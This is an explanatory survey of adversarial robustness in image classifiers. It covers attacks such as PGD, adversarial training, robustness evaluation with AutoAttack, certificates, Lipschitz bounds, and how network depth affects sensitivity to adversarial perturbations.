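# Robustness of very deep neural networks, and randomised or adaptive networks with guarantees

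## Attacks on classifiers, network depth and what a guarantee promises

Neural networks that label images can be very accurate and still easy to fool. An adversarial perturbation is a change deliberately chosen to turn a correct label into a wrong one, and it can be too slight for a person to notice. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues note in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) that people who build spam filters already knew of the problem, but it drew wide attention only after Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed it in deep image classifiers in 2014. Researchers then proposed many defences. Some train the network differently. Others change the network when it is used, either by choosing part of its configuration (its weights, layers, connections, precision and noise) at random for each prediction or by fitting the configuration to the input.

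### Layers, depth and width

An image classifier turns a list of numbers into one score per label and picks the label with the highest score. Much of the evidence on robustness comes from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the classifier takes 3,072 numbers and produces ten scores.

Between input and output, the numbers pass through a sequence of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum (often replacing negative values with zero) and outputs the results. Depth is the number of layers, and width is how many numbers each layer outputs. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that is large when the correct label scores low compared with the others.

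Very deep networks are hard to train as plain stacks of layers, so most have residual connections, which add each block's input to its output. Each block then only has to compute a correction to its input.

### How a small change flips a label

A simple classifier might compute a weighted sum of the 3,072 values, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and label the image "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a photograph of a cat scores +0.5. An attacker may change each value by at most 8/255 (about 0.031), which is eight steps on the usual 0–255 scale. The attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. If no value is too near the end of the scale to move that far, each change lowers the score by only about 0.0003, but all 3,072 together lower it by 0.96, to −0.46, and the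 classifier labels the photograph "dog". Random noise of the same size typically shifts the score by about 0.017, because the changes mostly cancel out.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that an attack can shift a linear model's score further as the number of inputs grows, even if the largest change to any one input stays the same. They tested this on logistic regression, a one-layer linear model, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel value could change by up to 0.25.

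They also held that deep networks fail for the same reason, because such networks behave almost linearly near any input. Later evidence weakens this claim. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an original image and its attacked version lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network's output bends more along the direction of attack than along a random one. The explanation that many small input changes add up to a large change in output is therefore exact for a single layer, but at best partial for a deep network.

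### The budget

The perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by a norm, which is a rule for measuring size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so the attack above has ℓ∞ size 8/255. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The same attack has ℓ2 size 1.74.

On CIFAR-10 the usual budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. Under the ℓ2 budget, an attacker can lower the cat's score by at most 0.28, to +0.22, so the classifier still labels the photograph a cat. The same classifier fails on the same photograph under the ℓ∞ budget, so a claim of robustness means little unless it states both the norm and the size of the budget. Neither norm captures what people notice, but Zhao (2026), in the monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, defends them on the narrower ground that they make the attacker's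 power explicit and reproducible.

### Adversarial risk, and who moves first

Adversarial risk is the expected error when the attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. For a fixed classifier $h$, with inputs $x$ and correct labels $y$ drawn from some data distribution, and a budget $\alpha$, it is

$$R_{\text{adv}}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\tau\|\le\alpha} \mathbf{1}\{h(x+\tau)\neq y\}\Big].$$

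The bracket equals 1 if any allowed change $\tau$ produces a wrong label and 0 if none does. The formula then averages this value over the data.

A randomised classifier $m$ has no single label for an input, only a probability for each label. Pinot and colleagues therefore replace the 1-or-0 with the chance of a wrong label:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\tau\|\le\alpha} \Pr_{\hat y\sim m(x+\tau)}(\hat y\neq y)\Big].$$

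Here the attacker picks the change before the random draw, and the error is an average over draws. Suppose a defence tosses a coin to choose between networks A and B, and that for some image one allowed change fools only A, another fools only B, and none fools both. Either change works half the time, so this image contributes 0.5 to the risk. An attacker who could see the toss before choosing would always succeed, and the image would contribute 1. In this example, randomising helps only because the attacker doesn't know the result of the toss. The benefit also shrinks with repeated attempts. Someone who can submit the same altered image ten times, with a fresh toss each time, gets at least one wrong label with probability 99.9%.

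Throughout, "white-box attacker" means someone who knows the whole network and the defence, including the probabilities behind any random draws but not their future outcomes. A fixed classifier makes no random draws, so this attacker knows everything about it.

### Projected gradient descent

Finding the worst allowed change exactly is out of reach for most deep networks, so attackers search for a bad one. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues put at the centre of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). In the ℓ∞ version:

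1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which shows for each value whether raising or lowering it makes the loss grow.
3. Move every value one fixed step in the harmful direction.
4. Pull any value that has left the budget back to its edge.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The formula for this is $x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\big)$, where $\eta$ is the step size, $L$ is the loss and $\Pi$ is the pulling back. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step from the original image, as large as the budget. On the one-layer cat classifier, that single step is enough to find the worst change.

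A gradient search on a deep network is not guaranteed to find the highest loss within the budget. The loss has many separate peaks, and the search may stop at a lower one, as Robey explains in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024). Mądry and colleagues found some evidence that this hardly matters. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the losses it reached were all similar. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better.

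### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Its aim, with $\theta$ for the weights, is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\tau\|\le\alpha} L(\theta, x+\tau, y)\Big].$$

In practice, the trainer takes a batch of labelled images, runs PGD on each one against the network's current weights, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. The trainer then repeats these steps on the next batch, using the updated weights.

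Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way, with seven PGD steps per image and a budget of 8/255. It labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly (its clean accuracy). It got 56.1% right under the one-step attack, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. When the attacker computed the 7-step perturbations on a separately trained copy of the network, it got 64.2% right, so evaluations that withhold the network from the attacker overstate its robustness.

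Running seven attack steps before each weight update takes roughly eight times the computation of ordinary training. It also lowers clean accuracy, since the same design reaches 95.2% when trained on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust networks from the public leaderboard RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design and found that this loss persists, with an average gap of 7.6 percentage points in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The most robust network in that comparison had 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, so there has been real progress since 2017.

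Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned to give every image the same label, while larger ones did not. They enlarged the networks by widening the layers, so their result doesn't show the effect of depth.

### What an attack measures

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still labels correctly after a given attack has altered them within the budget. If the attack fails on an image, either no harmful change exists or the search missed it, and one cannot tell which from the accuracy alone. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a better attack can only lower that bound.

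Reported robustness is sometimes absurdly high. Mądry and colleagues point to a paper that tested only the one-step attack and reported 70% accuracy when each pixel value could change by up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, although a change of just over 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same flat grey.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) made the retesting systematic with AutoAttack, a tool that runs four attacks and counts a network as failing on an image if any of them works. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and one searches at random without gradients. For 48 of 49 published networks with no random component, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage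 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. The robust accuracy of one network for handwritten digits fell from a reported 64.25% to zero.

In one of their cases, the search failed without any sign of trouble. A CIFAR-10 network appeared to have 79.67% robust accuracy under a PGD variant that used the usual loss, but had only 40.22% under the full set of attacks. Its scores were so large that the gradient of the loss rounded to zero nearly everywhere, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant, which doesn't change any predicted label, made PGD's estimate much more accurate.

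Adversarial training held up better. The robust accuracy of the network from Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, so their conjecture about PGD was nearly right for that network. AutoAttack is still the standard tool behind RobustBench, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), but a fixed set of attacks cannot account for every defence. In a 2019 checklist, summarised in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues advised evaluators to tailor attacks to the defence and check that the attacks have converged. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective.

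### Three kinds of guarantee

A guarantee is a proof, so no attack can overturn it while its assumptions hold. But researchers use the word for three different statements.

A **certificate for one input** is a proof that no change within a stated radius of that input alters the predicted label. For the one-layer cat classifier, this radius can be calculated exactly. The absolute values of its weights add up to 30.72, so an attacker who moves each input value by at most *r* can shift the score by at most 30.72 × *r*. The score is 0.5, so no change below 0.0163, or about 4.1/255, can flip the label. The exact calculation is usually too hard for many-layered networks, and Zhao describes methods that instead compute outer bounds on the scores. These methods never certify falsely, but they may fail to certify an input that is safe. Randomised smoothing, which adds random noise and takes a vote,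 gives certificates for the voting classifier instead of the original network.

A certificate guarantees that no attack within a given norm and radius can change the label a network assigns to a particular image. Each image needs its own certificate, and the certified label may still be wrong. Certified accuracy therefore counts only test inputs that have both a correct label and a certificate. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under an attack is an upper bound, and occasionally the two nearly meet. For one handwritten-digit network with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, Croce and Hein list a proven lower bound of 93.32% and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack.

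**A bound on average error over a data distribution.** Here the proof limits adversarial risk itself. Pinot and colleagues consider randomised classifiers whose label probabilities move by at most ε, in total variation distance, whenever the input moves within the budget. (Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of labels.) For these they prove

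$$R_{\text{adv}}(m) \le R(m) + \varepsilon,$$

where $R(m)$ is the ordinary error rate. The proof is short. The chance of a wrong label on an attacked input exceeds the chance on the original by at most ε, and averaging over the data preserves the inequality. To get such a classifier they add Gaussian noise to the input before an ordinary network labels it. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, their formula gives ε ≈ 0.38, so a classifier with 20% ordinary error has at most 58% error under attack.

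That holds on average over many inputs from the same distribution, but it gives no assurance about any particular image. An average failure rate of 58% could mean that some images always fail or that all images fail slightly more often than not. A small ε alone is also easy to achieve. A classifier that guesses uniformly at random has ε = 0 but, with ten classes, 90% error.

**Theorems about typical networks with random weights** fix a design, draw all the weights at random, and prove that with high probability over that draw the network has some property, such as that a small change flips its label at most inputs. The draw happens once, before anyone uses the network, and the attacker may know every weight. A randomised classifier instead makes a new draw for each prediction, after the attacker has chosen an input. Random-weight theorems can show how a given depth or width tends to affect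 a network before training. They give no guarantee for a trained network without a further argument, because training moves the weights away from a typical random draw.

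## How a small change to the input travels through many layers

Each layer of a network works on the output of the layer before it, including the effect of any change an attacker has made. If every layer magnifies that change slightly, a hundred layers could magnify it enormously. Theorems seem to disagree about whether this happens. Some suggest that depth makes a network more sensitive, others that it makes it less sensitive, and others that it hardly matters.

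### Multiplying the layers' constants

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify the distance between two inputs. Formally, it is the smallest $K$ for which $\|f(u)-f(v)\|\le K\|u-v\|$ for every pair $u,v$. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give a short proof of what happens when one function feeds another. If a layer $f$ has constant $K_1$ and the next layer $g$ has constant $K_2$, then

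$$\|g(f(u))-g(f(v))\|\;\le\; K_2\|f(u)-f(v)\|\;\le\; K_2K_1\|u-v\|.$$

Repeating the step for $L$ layers shows that the constant of the whole network is at most $K_1K_2\cdots K_L$. This is the product bound.

In the ℓ2 norm, the Lipschitz constant of a layer's weighted sums is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the greatest length the matrix can give to a vector of length 1. ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, has constant 1, so it never enlarges a change. The constant of a residual block is at most 1 plus the constant of the correction it adds to its input.

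If each correction has a Lipschitz constant of 0.1, each block has a constant of at most 1.1. The product bound is then 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, for 100 blocks and about 190 million for 200. Even with 100 blocks, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 might move the scores by as much as 6,900, which is too loose a limit to be useful.

If each constant is 1, the product stays at 1 however many layers there are, and the same attacker can move the scores by at most 0.5. Some designers build networks to meet this condition.

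Constants below 1 further limit how far an attack can move the scores, but they also limit how much the scores can differ between unrelated inputs. At 0.9 per layer, the product over 100 layers is about 0.00003. A photograph of a cat and one of a dog that lie 10 apart in ℓ2 distance would then get scores within 0.0003 of each other. Robustness depends on the constant relative to the margin, which is the gap between the score of the chosen label and the next highest score.

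### Why the product is usually too large

Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each layer has constant 2, so the product bound is 4. But together they return any pair of positive numbers unchanged, and the true constant is 1. The product bound is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most comes out as the direction the next layer stretches most.

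ReLU also removes part of the change, because a weighted sum that is negative both before and after the attack becomes zero both times. The product bound does not account for this. It also covers every possible pair of inputs, including ones that look nothing like a photograph.

Computing the true Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every network. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) shows how the constant grows in networks with random weights. The networks are fully connected, with $d$ inputs, one output and $L$ hidden layers of equal width $N$, and the hidden layers' weights are drawn from a Gaussian distribution with variance $2/N$. When the layers are wide enough and have no biases (constants added to the weighted sums), the ℓ2 constant lies, with high probability, between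 two fixed multiples of $\sqrt{d\ln(eL)}$.

This grows very slowly with depth, increasing by a factor of about 2.4 from one hidden layer to 100. By a standard result on random matrices, each square weight matrix here has a largest singular value near 2.83, so multiplying these values for 100 matrices gives a bound of more than 10⁴⁵.

The theorem requires very wide layers, with widths of order $dL^6\ln(eL)$. For CIFAR-10 images and 100 layers, that is more than 10¹⁶ neurons per layer, ignoring constant factors. The gap between Dirksen and colleagues' upper and lower bounds is also wider for networks with biases, because the upper bound then grows like the square root of the depth while the lower bound is the same as without biases. This is still a large improvement on earlier upper bounds for such networks, which grew exponentially with depth. These results are not measurements on trained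 networks, for which the product bound may be much looser or tighter.

### Average sensitivity under three initialisations

The Lipschitz constant describes the worst pair of inputs. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, studied an average instead. They define the perturbation stability of a network $f$ with weights $W$ as

$$\mathscr{P}(f,\epsilon)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\hat x,W}\big\|\nabla_x f(x;W)^{\top}(x-\hat x)\big\|_2,$$

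where $\hat x$ is a uniformly random point within ℓ2 distance $\epsilon$ of the input $x$. The gradient $\nabla_x f$ gives the slope of each score with respect to each input value, so the expression estimates how far a random change moves the scores. The average runs over inputs, random changes and random starting weights. Despite the name, a larger value means a less stable network.

This definition considers random changes to the input rather than changes chosen by an attacker. For a network with one output, this matters less than one might expect, because to first order a random change shifts the score, on average, by a fixed fraction of the shift from an equally large change in the worst direction. With 3,072 inputs, that fraction is about 1/70 at any depth. The measure therefore tracks the average slope, but it doesn't account for the inputs where the slope is steepest, the function's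 curvature between $x$ and $\hat x$, or the margin.

The result depends on the initialisation, the rule that sets the size of the random weights before training. Zhu and colleagues consider a fully connected ReLU network without biases, with $L$ layers, width $m$, $d$ inputs and $o$ outputs. Its inputs all have length 1. If the starting weights have standard deviation $\beta_1$ in the first layer, $\beta$ in the middle layers and $\beta_L$ in the last, then, up to a constant factor,

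$$\frac{\mathscr{P}(f,\epsilon)}{\epsilon}\;\lesssim\;\Big(\sqrt{L^3m^2\beta_1^2\beta_L^2}\;e^{-m/L^3}+\sqrt{m\,o\,\beta_1^2\beta_L^2}\Big)\,\gamma^{L-2},\qquad \gamma=\beta\sqrt{m/2}.$$

Three common initialisations give three versions of the bound:

| Initialisation | Variance in the middle layers | Bound on $\mathscr{P}/\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | $1/m$ | $\big(\sqrt{L^3m/d}\;e^{-m/L^3}+\sqrt{o/d}\big)\times 0.71^{\,L-2}$ |
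| He | $2/m$ | $\sqrt{L^3m/d}\;e^{-m/L^3}+\sqrt{o/d}$ |
| NTK (neural tangent kernel) | $2/m$ | $\sqrt{L^3m/o}\;e^{-m/L^3}+1$ |

The factor of 0.71 comes from the variance of the weights and the effect of ReLU. When a change passes through $m$ random weighted sums whose weights have variance $\beta^2$, its squared length is multiplied by $m\beta^2$ on average. ReLU then switches off about half of the sums, which reduces the factor to $m\beta^2/2$. Under He initialisation this equals 1, so the change keeps its length. Under LeCun initialisation it equals one half, so the length is multiplied by $\sqrt{1/2}\approx0.71$ at every layer.

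Under He and NTK initialisation, depth appears only in the term containing $L^3$. In the proof, this term bounds how far training can move the gradient from its starting value. The other term describes the starting weights. The "polynomial" harm from depth in these two cases therefore comes entirely from allowing for changes to the gradient during training.

Enough width can cancel the effect of depth on the bound. If we ignore the hidden constants, a He-initialised network with 3,072 inputs, ten outputs and ten layers of width 16,384 has a negligible $L^3$ term and a bound of about 0.06. With 100 layers of the same width, the bound is roughly 2,300. Returning the exponential factor to its earlier value takes a width of 16 million, because ten times the depth requires a thousand times the width. At a fixed depth, the $L^3$ term grows with the width $m$ until $m$ reaches $L^3/2$, then shrinks.

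These are upper bounds, and a rising upper bound does not prove that sensitivity rises. Zhu and colleagues converted two earlier bounds to their own measure for NTK initialisation, and both were more pessimistic. The bound of Huang and colleagues (2021) grows like $2^{(3L-5)/2}\sqrt m$, which is exponential in depth. The bound of Wu and colleagues (2021) grows polynomially with depth, but it also gets worse with width and requires $m$ to exceed roughly $L^{12}$.

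Zhu and colleagues also trained fully connected networks with two to ten layers and widths from 16 to 16,384, and the trends matched. Perturbation stability rose with depth under He initialisation and fell under LeCun initialisation. These networks were still much shallower than networks with a hundred layers.

### Does LeCun initialisation make deep networks robust?

The shrinkage under LeCun initialisation does not make an untrained network more robust, because it applies to the scores as well as to the attacker's change. Dividing every weight of a He-initialised network by $\sqrt2$ gives a LeCun-initialised network. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for positive $c$, this multiplies every score by $2^{-L/2}$ and leaves the ranking of the labels unchanged for every input, attacked or not. Exactly the same perturbations therefore fool both networks before training, even though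 $\mathscr{P}$ is about a million billion times smaller for the LeCun network when $L=100$.

Training cannot easily turn the shrinkage into an advantage. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles every score, so each score equals the dot product of its gradient and the input. For an input of length 1, a score of 1 therefore requires a gradient of length at least 1. A random change of size $\epsilon$ then moves that score by at least about $0.8\epsilon/\sqrt d$ on average, however deep the network is. With enough depth, the LeCun bound falls below this value, so a very deep network that satisfies the bound must have tiny scores and therefore tiny margins.

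Zhu and colleagues also note that deep networks with LeCun initialisation are hard to train because ReLU loses half the signal's energy at each layer. They describe the choice of depth as a trade-off between robustness and ease of training. But the scaling argument suggests that much of the apparent gain in robustness comes from measuring score changes without comparing them with the margin.

### When training moves the weights

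The theorem for deep networks assumes lazy training, in which a network fits its data while its weights barely move from their starting values. Zhu and colleagues checked this assumption by dividing the size of the total change in the weights by the size of the starting weights. The ratio stayed small throughout training for two-layer networks with He initialisation, and was smaller for wider networks.

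The result is different when the starting weights are very small. The weights then move far from their starting values during training, so the analysis for deep networks no longer applies. For this case, Zhu and colleagues proved a bound only for networks with two layers and one output, early in training. In that setting, wider networks are less sensitive. The bound doesn't show how depth affects sensitivity, and they say that extending it to deeper networks is difficult because the changes in different layers depend on one another.

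Training from very small initial weights can work in practice with little loss of clean accuracy. A 110-layer residual network trained this way reached 92.14% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.89% for the same design with He initialisation.

*If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) derives a bound in which further passes through the training data can improve clean accuracy while making robustness worse. The influence of the starting weights fades as training continues if the loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The loss of a deep network is not generally strongly convex in its weights, so this result does not directly apply.

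### How far a random network is from changing its label

In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2021) avoid the problem of shrinking scores by studying the distance to the nearest input with a different label. Their networks assign one of two labels and have random weights and biases and infinitely wide hidden layers. At infinite width, the score is a Gaussian process, meaning that its values at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. This lets them bound the chance that the score crosses zero anywhere near a given input.

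They prove that, with high probability, an attacker must change an input of $n$ values by at least about $1/\sqrt n$ of its norm, ignoring logarithmic factors. This fraction is the same in every ℓp norm and is about 1.8% for a CIFAR-10 image. They also cite geometric results according to which an attack of this relative size suffices against any classifier with non-zero error, so random networks are about as robust as this scaling allows.

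The bound doesn't depend on the number of layers or the variances of the weights and biases. The only architectural feature that affects it is how much the network reduces the number of pixels before its final layers. This fits the rescaling argument, since shrinking all the scores doesn't move the zero crossings. But the theorem assumes infinite width and fixed depth, so it doesn't cover networks whose depth is large relative to their width.

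The theorem's scaling is more informative than its numerical guarantee. An image of 3,072 random pixel values between 0 and 1 has an ℓ2 length of about 32. For such an image and a network that does not reduce the number of pixels, the theorem's explicit constants give a 90% guarantee that covers changes whose absolute values add up to at most 0.025. An attacker who moves every value by 8/255 makes a total change of about 96. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that their constants are not sharp.

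They prove a much stronger guarantee for a direction fixed in advance. In the same example, moving the image up to 1.95 in ℓ2 distance along that direction does not change the label, with 90% probability. That distance is nearly four times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An attacker's advantage comes from being able to search for a direction after seeing the network.

Experiments on untrained residual networks, attacked at random inputs, support the predicted scaling. They used 200 networks for each input size $n$, with ten inputs per network. The median distance to a successful attack grew like $\sqrt n$ in the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes), stayed level in ℓ2 and fell like $1/\sqrt n$ in ℓ∞.

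They then trained networks of the same design on two-label tasks. Training to tell odd from even handwritten digits barely changed the distance on real images. Training on CIFAR-10, with the ten classes split into two groups of five, cut it by roughly a factor of three. The CIFAR-10 networks were also overfitted, with accuracy 16.3 percentage points lower on test images than on training images. So an estimate from a theorem about random weights can have the right order of magnitude and still overstate a trained network's robustness by a factor of three.

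### Smooth fits need many parameters

Bubeck and Sellke asked in 2021 how smooth any model can be if it fits its training data. Their "law of robustness" applies to $n$ noisy training examples with $d$ input values each. As *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a model that fits such data needs at least on the order of $nd$ parameters (adjustable weights) to keep its Lipschitz constant bounded, far more than it needs for the fit alone. The law assumes isoperimetry, which roughly means that the data are spread out so that a smooth function takes nearly the same value on most of them.

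CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so $nd$ is about 154 million. A fully connected network has roughly $Lm^2$ weights, so it could reach that number with ten layers of width 3,900 or 100 layers of width 1,240. The law gives the same bound for both. Its condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a network with plenty of parameters can still be very sensitive.

A smooth fit to the training data does not by itself mean low error on new data under attack, which researchers call robust generalisation. Bubeck and Sellke left the connection as an open problem, and More and colleagues take a step towards it for squared error. Suppose the labels contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the model has Lipschitz constant $K$ and mean squared training error $\hat R$, and the attacker may move each input by $\rho$. The attack can shift any prediction by at most $K\rho$, so the training error under attack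 is at most $(\sqrt{\hat R}+K\rho)^2$. On new data, no model can have an expected error below $\sigma^2$. The gap between the two is therefore at least

$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\hat R}+K\rho\big)^2.$$

With $\sigma^2=0.25$, $\hat R=0.01$ and $K\rho=0.1$, the training error under attack is at most 0.04, while the error on new data is at least 0.25. The model looks robust on its training data because it is smooth and has memorised the noise.

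More and colleagues use this gap to derive lower bounds on $K$. For all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, the bound is of order $n^{1/d}$, which Wu and colleagues had already proved in 2023 for arbitrary bounded data. If the functions are restricted to those with small loss under attack, the bound also depends on the attack radius $\rho$ and on how small that loss is.

Both results are weak for images. With $n = 50{,}000$ images of $d = 3{,}072$ values each, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.004. The more detailed bound is useful only if a multiple of $n^{-1/d}$ is smaller than the amount by which the training error falls below the noise. That amount cannot exceed 1, and $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.996. Reducing $n^{-1/d}$ to 0.1 would take $10^{3072}$ images. These bounds depend on the number of parameters only under a further assumption such as isoperimetry. More and colleagues report no experiments.

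### Why the answers differ

| Result | What it bounds | Weights | Role of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | Largest magnification, from above | Any | Exponential if the layers' constants exceed 1 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Average effect of a random ℓ2 change on the scores, from above | Close to their random start | Falls under LeCun; rises under He and NTK unless width far exceeds $L^3$ |
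| Dirksen and colleagues | Largest magnification in any ℓp norm, from above and below | Random, very wide, no biases | Square root of a logarithm |
| De Palma and colleagues | Distance to the nearest label change, from below | Random, infinitely wide | None |
| Bubeck and Sellke | ℓ2 Lipschitz constant, from below | Any that fit noisy data | Only through the number of parameters |

Most of these results are compatible. Under He initialisation, the bound from Zhu and colleagues no longer depends on depth once the width is well above $L^3$. Dirksen and colleagues assume even wider networks and find that the worst case hardly depends on depth either. The pessimistic result applies to networks that are narrow for their depth, and there it is only an upper bound.

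Narrow, deep networks can also make the law of robustness seem to conflict with the theorem on lazy training. A network of 100 layers and width 1,240 has about as many parameters as the law requires for CIFAR-10, but its width is far below $L^3$, which is a million. The law therefore does not rule out a smooth fit, but the theorem on lazy training gives no useful guarantee that training from a He initialisation will find one.

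The choice of norm can also change the size of the Lipschitz constant. For the random networks that Dirksen and colleagues studied, the constant grows like $\sqrt d$ when the input change is measured in ℓ2 and like $d$ when it is measured in ℓ∞, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With 3,072 inputs, $\sqrt d$ and $d$ differ by a factor of about 55.

The largest gap is between random and trained weights. The sharper results on depth apply only to networks whose weights are random or close to random. They do not establish whether adding layers helps or hurts a deep network whose weights have changed a lot during training.

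## What experiments show when networks are made deeper

The evidence on depth in trained networks comes from experiments that attack networks of different depths. The results depend heavily on how the networks were trained. When networks were trained only on unaltered inputs, layers beyond the first few made little difference to robustness on photographs, and deeper models were easier to fool in one study of network traffic. With adversarial training, deeper networks have usually had higher robust accuracy, but the gains were a few percentage points and depth was rarely the only thing that changed.

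### Ordinary training

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, trained three small networks on CIFAR-10, with one, two and three convolutional hidden layers, which slide small sets of weights, called filters, across the image. For each image, the researchers searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that switched the network's label and divided its length by the image's length. The average ratio rose clearly from one layer to two, but only marginally from two to three. In a one-layer network, the number of filters made almost no difference to this ratio.

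Fawzi and colleagues stopped training early where necessary, so all three networks had an error rate of about 35%. Matching the error rates matters because a network that is better at the task may be harder to fool for that reason alone. However, stopping early means the networks may have had different amounts of training.

They also compared VGG-16 and VGG-19, plain stacks of 16 and 19 layers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For both, changing the image by about 0.3% of its length was enough to switch the label. This is close to the 1/√n that De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd later derived for random networks of any depth, which is 0.26% for the n = 150,528 input values of a VGG network. But the two networks differ by only three layers, and the match with the 1/√n result is a single data point.

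*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) found that attacks on intrusion detectors, which label records of network traffic as harmless or malicious, succeeded more often on average as the networks got deeper. This held for all three attacks tested: the fast gradient sign method, PGD and a variant of PGD without the random start. The experiments covered about 2,200 configurations of fully connected networks with one to five hidden layers. They also varied the number of input features from 12 to 123, the nonlinear function and the use of dropout, which switches off random units during training.

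The hidden layers had 64, 128 or 512 units, and the mix differed between the five designs, so width changed along with depth. All the attacks used gradients, and ReLU networks resisted them best, which elShehaby and Matrawy attribute to gradient masking. ReLU has zero slope for negative inputs, so the attack has no gradient to follow there. An attack that didn't use gradients might therefore have fooled the ReLU networks more often. Masking by ReLU can't fully explain the depth trend, though, because the trend also appeared with two smoother activation functions.

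Their most striking comparison is even less informative about depth. When attacks could change each feature by up to 0.5 standard deviations, fewer than 30% succeeded against an undefended one-layer network, while more than half succeeded against adversarially trained networks with four and five layers. But the one-layer network used 30 features and the others used all 123, so the same limit per feature allowed about four times as much total change to the deeper networks' inputs.

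Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, compared depths within a single network. They trained three hidden layers of 1,000 units one at a time, training each to keep images of the same class close together and images of different classes apart. They then classified images from each layer's output. Accuracy fell more slowly for the deeper layers as the attack grew stronger. The constant width is an advantage of this comparison, but the only tests were the one-step gradient attack and random noise, which are too weak to show that the deeper layers would withstand a determined attacker.

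### Adversarial training with up to 638 layers

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained much deeper networks on ImageNet with a budget of 16/255. They used ResNets, residual networks named after their number of layers. The networks in the depth comparison were trained only on attacked images, generated with 30 steps of PGD. The test attack ran for 2,000 steps but targeted one randomly chosen wrong label per image. Such an attack is easier to resist than one that succeeds with any wrong label, so the scores are not comparable with AutoAttack results.

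| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Robust ÷ clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.1 | 42.2 | 68.0 |
| ResNet-200 | 63.5 | 43.8 | 69.0 |
| ResNet-338 | 65.4 | 44.6 | 68.2 |
| ResNet-518 | 66.7 | 46.2 | 69.3 |
| ResNet-638 | 67.2 | 46.7 | 69.5 |

In adversarial training, going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points of robust accuracy. Training the same two designs on unaltered images showed a gain of only 0.5 points of clean accuracy from the extra layers. Xie and Yuille conclude that networks deep enough for ordinary classification are too shallow for adversarial training, because attacked images are harder to fit.

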